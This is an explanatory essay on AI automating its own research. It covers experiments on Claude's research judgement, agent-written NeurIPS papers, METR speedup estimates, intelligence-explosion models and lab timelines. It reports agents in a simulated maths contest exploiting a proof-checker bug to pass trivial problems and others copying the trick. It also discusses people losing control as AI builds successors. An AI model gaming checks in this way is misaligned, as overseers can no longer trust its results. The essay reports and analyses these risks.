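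Anthropic presents this as an open-ended research project, though it acknowledges that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, class the same project with tasks that have a fixed metric, because its score comes from an automatic check of the trained model's performance. This matters for the forecasts because agents that need a score can improve whatever people have learned to measure, but an automated AI researcher would also have to work on questions that nobody has supplied a score for.

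### Choosing the next step

Where there is no score, much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested this using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The experiment had three steps:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments at which the researcher took a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track.
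2. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each what it would do next.
3. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic picked moments when its staff were making a mistake, and it says that the comparison is not like for like, so the result does not show that Claude has better research judgement than the staff. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

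Anthropic ran this second test to check whether the judge was biased. The result rules out blanket favouritism, since a judge that simply preferred Claude's suggestions would have preferred them at the strong moments too, but hindsight could still have biased the comparison. The judge had information about how the researcher's step turned out, while nobody had tried the model's. This favours the model at the 129 weak moments, where the researcher's step was a known mistake, and the researcher at the 127 strong ones, where it was a known success. The real difference between the two sets is therefore probably smaller than 64% against 20%.

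The two results can be combined in a rough way. Suppose every decision is of one kind or the other, and the researcher goes astray in a share p of them. The model then wins

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of all comparisons, which comes to half when p is about 0.68. On these figures, Claude Mythos Preview would equal the researchers overall only if they went wrong at two decisions out of three.

The improvement over time is better evidence than either figure alone, because each model faced the same 129 moments. But sampling error on each figure is about eight percentage points in either direction, so the 13-point rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. A model this good is already useful for a second opinion. However, researchers don't know when they are about to go wrong, and always taking the model's advice would mean giving up good ideas as well as bad ones.

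### Letting experts judge whole projects

Kirgis and colleagues, a group from universities, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested research judgement over days instead of single steps. They obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question without its findings. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is built to handle. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credits for the model, further credits for experiments, and unrestricted web access. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

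The usual alternative, sending AI-written papers to a conference anonymously, is a poor test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, it found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the one that was accepted.

The authors rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering impressed them. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The collaborators were more realistic about the papers, giving a median chance of 30% that one would earn at least a weak acceptance.

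The agents' mistakes were mostly in choosing what to do. The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial data, and dropped it when the test failed. One then concluded from a few unsuccessful signals that no signal of that kind could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Neither agent spent half its budget for the model, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

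The agents could have a copy of the model review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found most damaging, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to run a different experiment. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better research agents. They can't tell whether this reviewer is reliable, though, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

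Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. The software around the model might have limited its performance, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software failed in much the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

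A deeper objection is that AI companies may not need much research of this kind. Favaro and Clark argue that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an agent that could never get a paper into NeurIPS might still speed up progress a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions. But fixing what breaks requires noticing that an approach has failed and starting again, and the agents were bad at that.

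### Rating how much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026, using a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0 people do the work without AI, and at level 5 AI does it with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at level 3 performs large portions of a task under close direction, while at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

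Anthropic had its own models make these ratings of Claude's work, using Slack messages and other records that staff wrote for other purposes. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI assess AI's work, and that companies have no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The scale also makes the change look more abrupt than it may have been. If Claude went from doing 45% of a typical task to doing 55%, it would pass from less than half the task to most of it, and a lot of work could reach level 4 at once.

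OpenAI's claim to have an automated "research intern" has a similar weakness. Sam Altman set the goal of "an intern-level AI research assistant" in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. People had to step in during over half of the system's successes on tasks of four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they need it on the same tasks, so outsiders can't assess the claim. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

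The success rates behind the claim leave out tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automatic classifier labeled uncertain. If failures are labeled uncertain more often than successes, the rates are too high. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of it in August. Anthropic similarly describes people choosing the direction and AI doing a growing share of the work that follows.

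Companies decide which of these numbers to publish and when. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases and is not enough to forecast where such research will lead.

### The pace of the whole company

The forecasts depend on how fast the models improve, and AI's measured effect on that pace is much smaller than the self-reported one. Anthropic gives estimates in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. According to Zvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the company's speedup at 1.5 times or more, and the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7, neither of which amounts to a sustained doubling.

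METR's outside assessment came out a few weeks later, on November 5. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to unreleased models' results, data on training and computing power, and interviews with employees. They estimated a speedup of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that this is higher than the Haiku card's figure because METR included newer unreleased models. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast at well-specified tasks, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. The company's 1.7 is well inside both ranges, so the two estimates differ less than headlines about a doubling suggest.

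METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without that contribution would have been about 1.2. In that case, AI's added help made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast, when individuals were reporting a factor of 12.

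Some of the difference arises because staff compared themselves with having no AI at all, while METR compared the past year with a period when staff already used weaker models. Another reason is that a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run and for colleagues to decide what to do with the results. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort as agents take over the rest, which would widen the gap between a person's output and the company's progress.

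METR's estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. However, Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

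Readers still have to take much of the estimate on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

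In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration under way. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company has reasons to impress investors and customers with its progress, but it may also have reasons to give a low estimate in a risk report, where a higher one could oblige it to act.

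## Whether AI research by AI speeds itself up

METR's estimates imply that AI's added help made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. Forecasters who agree about everything AI does today can still expect very different things by 2030. One may treat the speedup as a single gain, like a move to faster computers, while another may expect the faster progress to produce models that help even more, so that progress speeds up again.

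### One trip round the loop

Suppose a company has trained a model that can do AI research without help. The company runs many copies, which look for better training methods, better data and ways to run the model with less computation. It uses what they find to train a more capable successor or to run more copies on the same chips, so it can do more research each month. But the next improvement will be harder to find, because the copies have already found the easy ones. Progress speeds up only if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

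Eth and Davidson analysed this contest in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They expected the loop to begin with a jump in the amount of research. The computing power that trained a leading model in early 2025 could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. The jump would be much smaller if the first capable models were slow. If a model needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that automation might shorten this to a month or two.

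They then asked what would happen if the company got no more chips. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including a model's design, its training data and the programs around it.

### A model with one parameter

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let I be all the research effort so far. The model assumes that

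S = I^r

The exponent r is the return to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives an example in which doubling the number of researchers quadruples the efficiency of the software, so r is 2.

When AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as many researchers. Effort therefore accumulates at a rate proportional to S. In suitable units,

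dI/dt = S

Combining the two equations gives the growth rate of software:

(dS/dt) / S = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is below 1, the exponent on the right is negative, so growth slows as software improves, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and software grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and S reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects S to actually become infinite, but the equation might describe a long stretch of growth before some limit stops it.

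Doubling times show the same thing. To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so the time changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) / 2. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

| r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time for all five |
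|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |

The starting speed matters as well as r. Eth and Davidson worked out a fizzle with r at 0.7 in which the first doubling takes only one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly improvement from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. So even a forecaster who is confident that r is below 1 can't be sure the transition will be slow.

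### Estimating r

We can estimate r from past improvements in AI software by comparing how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI found that this computation halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers in the field to measure effort, it estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

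Epoch AI's central estimates of r for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also made a cruder estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on median efficiency rising 28% a year while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year.

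Eth and Davidson's best guess for current AI was between 1 and 4. This includes two increases, each perhaps a doubling, for improvements made after a model's main training and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because research would probably yield less if computing power stopped growing. All three adjustments are judgements. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", but their final range runs from half the threshold of 1 to double it, so it gives little reason to expect an explosion rather than a fizzle.

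### The parts that stay slow

The model assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, Amdahl's law limits the gain. The law comes from computing, where it describes what happens when only part of a program runs faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster that share goes. If AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster, the whole project goes only 3.6 times faster. A ten-week project would still take 2.8 weeks, two of them for the part that AI did not help with. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the whole project would go only five times faster.

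Anthropic cites the law to explain why human code review became a bottleneck there. Suppose a change used to take four days to write and one day to review. If writing becomes ten times faster, the change takes 1.4 days, and review accounts for over 70% of that time. Anthropic has met the same problem outside engineering, where staff working with capable models come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

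Amdahl's law also means that automating the last few tasks speeds up research more than automating the many before them. If AI does its share of the work a hundred times faster than people, the overall speedup is 4.8 when that share is 80%, about 50 when it is 99%, and 100 when it is 100%. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then a very large one as it approached full automation, so a small speedup today is weak evidence against a forecast of fast progress.

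The formula is a little too pessimistic because it treats the division of work as fixed. A company whose reviewers are overwhelmed can stop reviewing low-risk code or choose projects that need less review. It will get more done but may also make more mistakes.

### How long each trip takes

In the equation for S, better software starts improving itself immediately, but in practice a company must first design, train and test a successor. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time" and shows that it largely determines how explosive growth can be.

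Capability can approach infinity at a finite date only if the loop runs infinitely many times before then, so the trips around it must shorten quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. If they take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total is two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, and capability never reaches infinity at a finite date. The same is true if no trip can be shorter than a week, however much each trip achieves. If the trips do shorten fast enough, capability approaches infinity at a finite date even if each trip adds only the same fixed amount.

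Ord's example of an explosion comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI would take over making computers faster. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and their speed becomes infinite after a total of four years. But chip factories take time to build, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the cycles of any real feedback loop can keep getting shorter without limit.

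In the equation, with r at 2 as in the earlier example, the eleventh to twentieth doublings take less than six weeks altogether, but training a leading model can take several months. If a company needed at least three months for each new generation, and each generation doubled the level of software, growth would settle at four doublings a year, which is a sixteenfold annual improvement but still ordinary exponential growth.

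Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. In the usual equations this happens only in special cases, such as when capability A grows at the rate A × log(A). But if each pass through the loop takes some minimum time, it is the normal result whenever each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would eventually exceed any exponential but would still be finite on every date.

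Eth and Davidson had considered training time and thought it would delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a company can finish training in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to build a better model. Ord accepts that generation times can fall a lot, but he expects each kind of loop to reach a minimum generation time. Developing new chip-making technology takes decades. Rewriting the program around a model may take seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system and soon stops helping.

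Ord's argument about infinity is persuasive, but his result is less reassuring than it may seem. As he points out, a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

He also warns that some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A machine that never fails has an infinite average time between failures. Likewise, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean only that a model never failed at the kind of task METR uses. The model could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples, or at work nobody knows how to score.

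### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop as it is now. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This is a lower bar than Ord's, because progress can accelerate without heading for infinity. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

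(algorithmic efficiency from research effort) × (research effort from AI capability) × (AI capability from algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The first of these is r, except that Cunningham and colleagues count both people and computing power as research effort. A high r can't sustain the acceleration if another elasticity is too low. With elasticities of 2, 0.4 and 1, for example, the product is 0.8 and the acceleration dies out.

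Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents were launched. At that rate, productivity doubles every eight points, rather than every five as the loop would require.

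The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which tend to be too high, so the true shortfall may be larger. The shortfall may also be shrinking. Self-reported uplift at Anthropic doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the internal model of October. Taken literally, that would put the company past the threshold if the two models were fewer than five index points apart, but the doubling is based on interviews and informal polls. The shortfall could instead grow if Ramez Naam is right that benchmark gains carry over less and less to real research at OpenAI.

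The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 2.5-fold, for the main phase of training at frontier scale, to tenfold, for the whole process. They put yearly growth at two- to threefold for staff and 3.3-fold for chips. If research effort grows threefold a year, r is 0.8 on the lowest efficiency estimate and 2.1 on the highest. If r were two-thirds higher than the value behind the 15% threshold, the current loop would already be about strong enough.

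In July, METR (2026) published a note by two of the economists, who called their calibration "very loose" and said it was meant as a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% estimate is therefore reasonable grounds to think the loop doesn't sustain itself yet, but not to assume it won't next year.

The pace of progress is not enough to show whether AI research by AI speeds itself up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this feedback loop with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The number could pass 1 before anyone saw an acceleration, and progress could also be very fast with the number below 1 if money and chips were driving it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as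 before is therefore compatible with a number above or below 1. Ord adds that even an accurate measurement today can't establish how the loop will behave later, because its strength may change as AI improves.

### Computing power as a limit

The strongest evidence against a software-only explosion is that most ideas for improving AI are of little use until someone has tested them, and testing takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If research needs thought and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, millions of AI systems doing research on the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

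Past estimates of r may therefore attribute to researchers progress that depended on growing computing power. Larger computers also let researchers try algorithms that only work at large scale, and each increase in computing power gave them a new set of easy discoveries. With a fixed stock of chips, these easy discoveries would run out.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. AI systems doing the research could design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, and work on things that need little computation, such as prompts. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

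Many of the most valuable improvements may be hard to find in small experiments, which weakens the reply about small models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over five years, that is a gain of about eightfold at small scale and nearly a hundredfold at frontier scale. Another study tried to measure directly how well research labour can replace experimental computing power, but its results were inconclusive.

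The stock of chips probably won't stay fixed. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at AI companies. This is a second way for AI to speed up its own development, but it depends on how fast people can build chip factories and power stations. Anthropic expects that if AI took over its own development, the pace would depend entirely on the available computing power and on how quickly AI found ways to use it more efficiently. So the compute objection is stronger as an argument that an explosion's speed would be limited than as an argument that AI can't automate research.

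### Research judgement as a limit

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

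Researchers at the frontier laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and not random. The interviews also took place before coding agents became much more useful late that year.

Newer evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve a version from March 2026 that people had already optimised heavily. The models made only small improvements.

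Claude's 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's internal test looks very different, but the starting code in that test left a lot of room for improvement. Together, the two results fit the common observation that AI agents contribute to research by picking the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) set out to model this observation in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, where they compare an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it speeds up the harvest at first, but once those branches are bare, the harvest goes only as fast as people on ladders can pick.

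Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, the total would only halve. Improvement in some parts of the work also has a fixed limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that use. A spurt could still be large, and a better model might find improvements that earlier models could not.

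Anthropic offers two answers to the judgement objection. It suggests that "research taste" may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it did with explaining jokes. This is possible, but success with jokes is weak evidence about a skill whose results may take months to appear. Anthropic also argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good taste, because people would spend their time on the few percent of the work that involves setting direction, and each person would direct far more research.

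Amdahl's law supports only part of this second argument. If setting direction is 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, progress becomes 20 times faster, which would be an enormous gain, but then stays at that speed. To go faster still, people would have to set direction faster or leave more of it to AI, which would then need some of the judgement it is assumed to lack.

The loop may also need less judgement than the objection assumes. AI can keep improving AI if it is good at the work that improves algorithms, and much of that work is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate, perhaps along with mathematics and programming, while AI remained mediocre at work where success is hard to verify. Anthropic instead expects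 an automated AI researcher's skills to transfer to the rest of science. If they don't, a company could have AI that improves itself very quickly and still be far from Amodei's country of geniuses.

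## The trajectories and dates that lab researchers give

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development must also estimate how far the process will go and by when. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures, in which progress stalls while today's AI spreads, AI does most AI research under human direction, or AI builds its own successors. Researchers at Google DeepMind have described the possible routes beyond human-level AI, and several laboratory leaders have given dates. Many of these dates refer to different events, so comparing them takes some care.

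### Anthropic's three futures

Progress could stall for several reasons. Larger models and more data might bring smaller and smaller gains. The judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from scaling, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea as important as the Transformer. Chips or electricity could also run short, gradually or suddenly.

Favaro and Clark expect major changes even if models never improve again. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software, faster than people could fix them. But Favaro and Clark include the possibility of a stall mainly "for completeness", because every ability Anthropic can measure has followed the same rising curve so far. This is good evidence against an early stall in those abilities, though it is weaker evidence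 about research judgement, which Anthropic has mostly tested one step at a time.

Favaro and Clark think we are probably heading for a future in which AI does most of AI development while people choose the directions and judge the results. They suggest that a company of 100 people, which can increasingly do the work of 1,000 with today's models, could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The last figure is hard to reconcile with people still being in charge. By Amdahl's law, a thousandfold gain is possible only if people do no more than 0.1% of the original work, but elsewhere in the essay Favaro and Clark suppose that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of it. Even at 1%, the limit is a hundredfold gain. People could exceed that limit by setting fewer and broader goals, but they would then leave more of the judgement to AI.

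Favaro and Clark call it plausible that AI could build its own successors if capabilities keep growing and models also acquire the inventiveness behind major human discoveries. People would then mostly oversee and check a "virtual lab" run by AI. Favaro and Clark are least sure about alignment, meaning whether the models would reliably do what people intend. Well-aligned models might solve problems that people have not, or be wise enough to stop. Otherwise, the occasional faults of today's models could grow worse as models build new models, until people lose control.

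In *Import AI 455*, the newsletter issue that gives his 60% estimate, Clark (2026) illustrates how such faults could compound. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate in each generation, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This assumes that nobody corrects any errors, so it shows why the checks matter but not how accurate the method would be with them.

Clark sees a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its successor by the end of 2028, but in an essay he co-wrote a month later, he expects people to keep directing research. Both forecasts could be right if human direction lasts only a couple of years, or if a model could train a successor by itself while people still decided what kind of successor they wanted. Clark thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but is unsure how much of the research it can automate.

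### Google DeepMind's routes to superintelligence

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, assume that human-level AI will arrive at some point and ask what could happen next. The team, which includes Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, published the report in June. They use three levels of intelligence:

- AGI performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already exceed people at many tasks, so the first AGI would be superhuman in some respects.
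- ASI, artificial superintelligence, outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. As a minimum, it would beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so that they can't win by building an ASI first.
- Universal AI is a theoretical limit, an agent with the best possible average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run it, but increasingly powerful systems could approximate it.

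Genewein and colleagues base their projections on "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computation can achieve. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. If that continued for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion.

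Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of running today's models to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Anthropic's stall would therefore still bring change, because work that only the richest companies can now afford would become available to almost anyone. The saving would be smaller if most useful work came to require much larger models.

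The effect of additional computation on the most capable models is less clear. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between. Amodei is more confident, writing that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities". The laws predict a model's loss, so he is also assuming that lower loss will keep improving models' abilities at a useful rate.

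The report describes four routes from AGI to ASI, which could be followed at the same time:

- Companies could keep scaling up computation, models and data.
- Researchers could change the algorithms. Genewein and colleagues report "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods won't reach even AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Some of these additions would extend current methods, while a completely new approach would be almost impossible to forecast.
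- Many AGIs could work together as a company or a market and achieve more than any of them could alone. Unlike a human chief executive, an AI one could in effect talk to every employee.
- AI could improve itself recursively. It could do this by writing better code, by producing data that trains its successors, or by dividing work among specialists and using the savings to run more of them.

Collective work is the most interesting of these routes because it doesn't require any single model to exceed human ability. If individual models stopped improving at human level, a company could still run millions of them. It is an open question whether near-identical copies would work much better together than separately, since human groups benefit from members who know different things.

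The report also lists seven possible bottlenecks. Data could run out. Money, chips and energy might fall short. Neural networks trained by current methods might not be enough. Research could get harder, and AI might be unable to form new concepts. Evaluation might not keep up with more capable systems, and governments or companies might deliberately slow development.

Genewein and colleagues are fairly relaxed about research getting harder. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that some of this growth comes from higher spending. Without it, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase takes almost two years. The comparison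 also covers only the AI researchers' thinking, and they might still have to wait for experiments.

The difficulty with new concepts, which Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier", is more serious. Current models learn mostly from human writing, which already contains concepts such as force and gravity. They doubt that a model trained on an equal amount of text from before Newton could work out general relativity. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a similar test in 2025, asking whether AI could discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. He said it clearly couldn't yet. If AI has to form such concepts by observing the physical world, the speed of experiments would limit progress, however many chips a company had.

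Evaluation may become a problem sooner. Developers need to tell whether a new model is better, but a strong model can exploit mistakes in an automatic test. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. A company that used scores from a flawed test to guide automated research could end up improving its models' ability to cheat.

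### The dates now on offer

Genewein and colleagues give no odds for any route or bottleneck. They say only that AGI may come within reach "perhaps within the next decade or less". At a summit in India in February 2026, Hassabis suggested that AGI might arrive within five years, according to Machine Heart's *DeepMind Report Maps Four Paths from AGI to Superintelligence (ASI)*.

Kokotajlo, a former lab employee, also forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

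| Who and when | Date or odds | What would arrive | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | "likely" if scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer" | Powerful AI | Conditional forecast |
| Clark, May 2026 | "30%" for 2027, "~60%" by the end of 2028 | A frontier model able to train its successor without human help | Forecast with odds |
| Favaro and Clark for Anthropic, June 2026 | "could" happen in 2027, if the trend holds | AI capable of tasks that take a person weeks | Conditional forecast |
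| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Company target |
| Hassabis, February 2026, reported by Machine Heart | might arrive within five years | AGI | Possibility, without odds |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | "perhaps within the next decade or less" | AI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks | Possibility, without odds |
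| Former OpenAI staff: Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project, spring 2026 | "mid 2028" | An automated coder | Median forecast |

Clark's forecast is the easiest to analyse because he gives two probabilities, 30% for 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. He doesn't expect the event in 2026, so about 30% is left for 2028. If the event has not happened by the end of 2027, his figures imply a 30/70, or 43%, chance that it happens the following year. He would take a miss to mean that AI needed a new human invention, so much of his remaining 40% presumably lies well beyond 2029.

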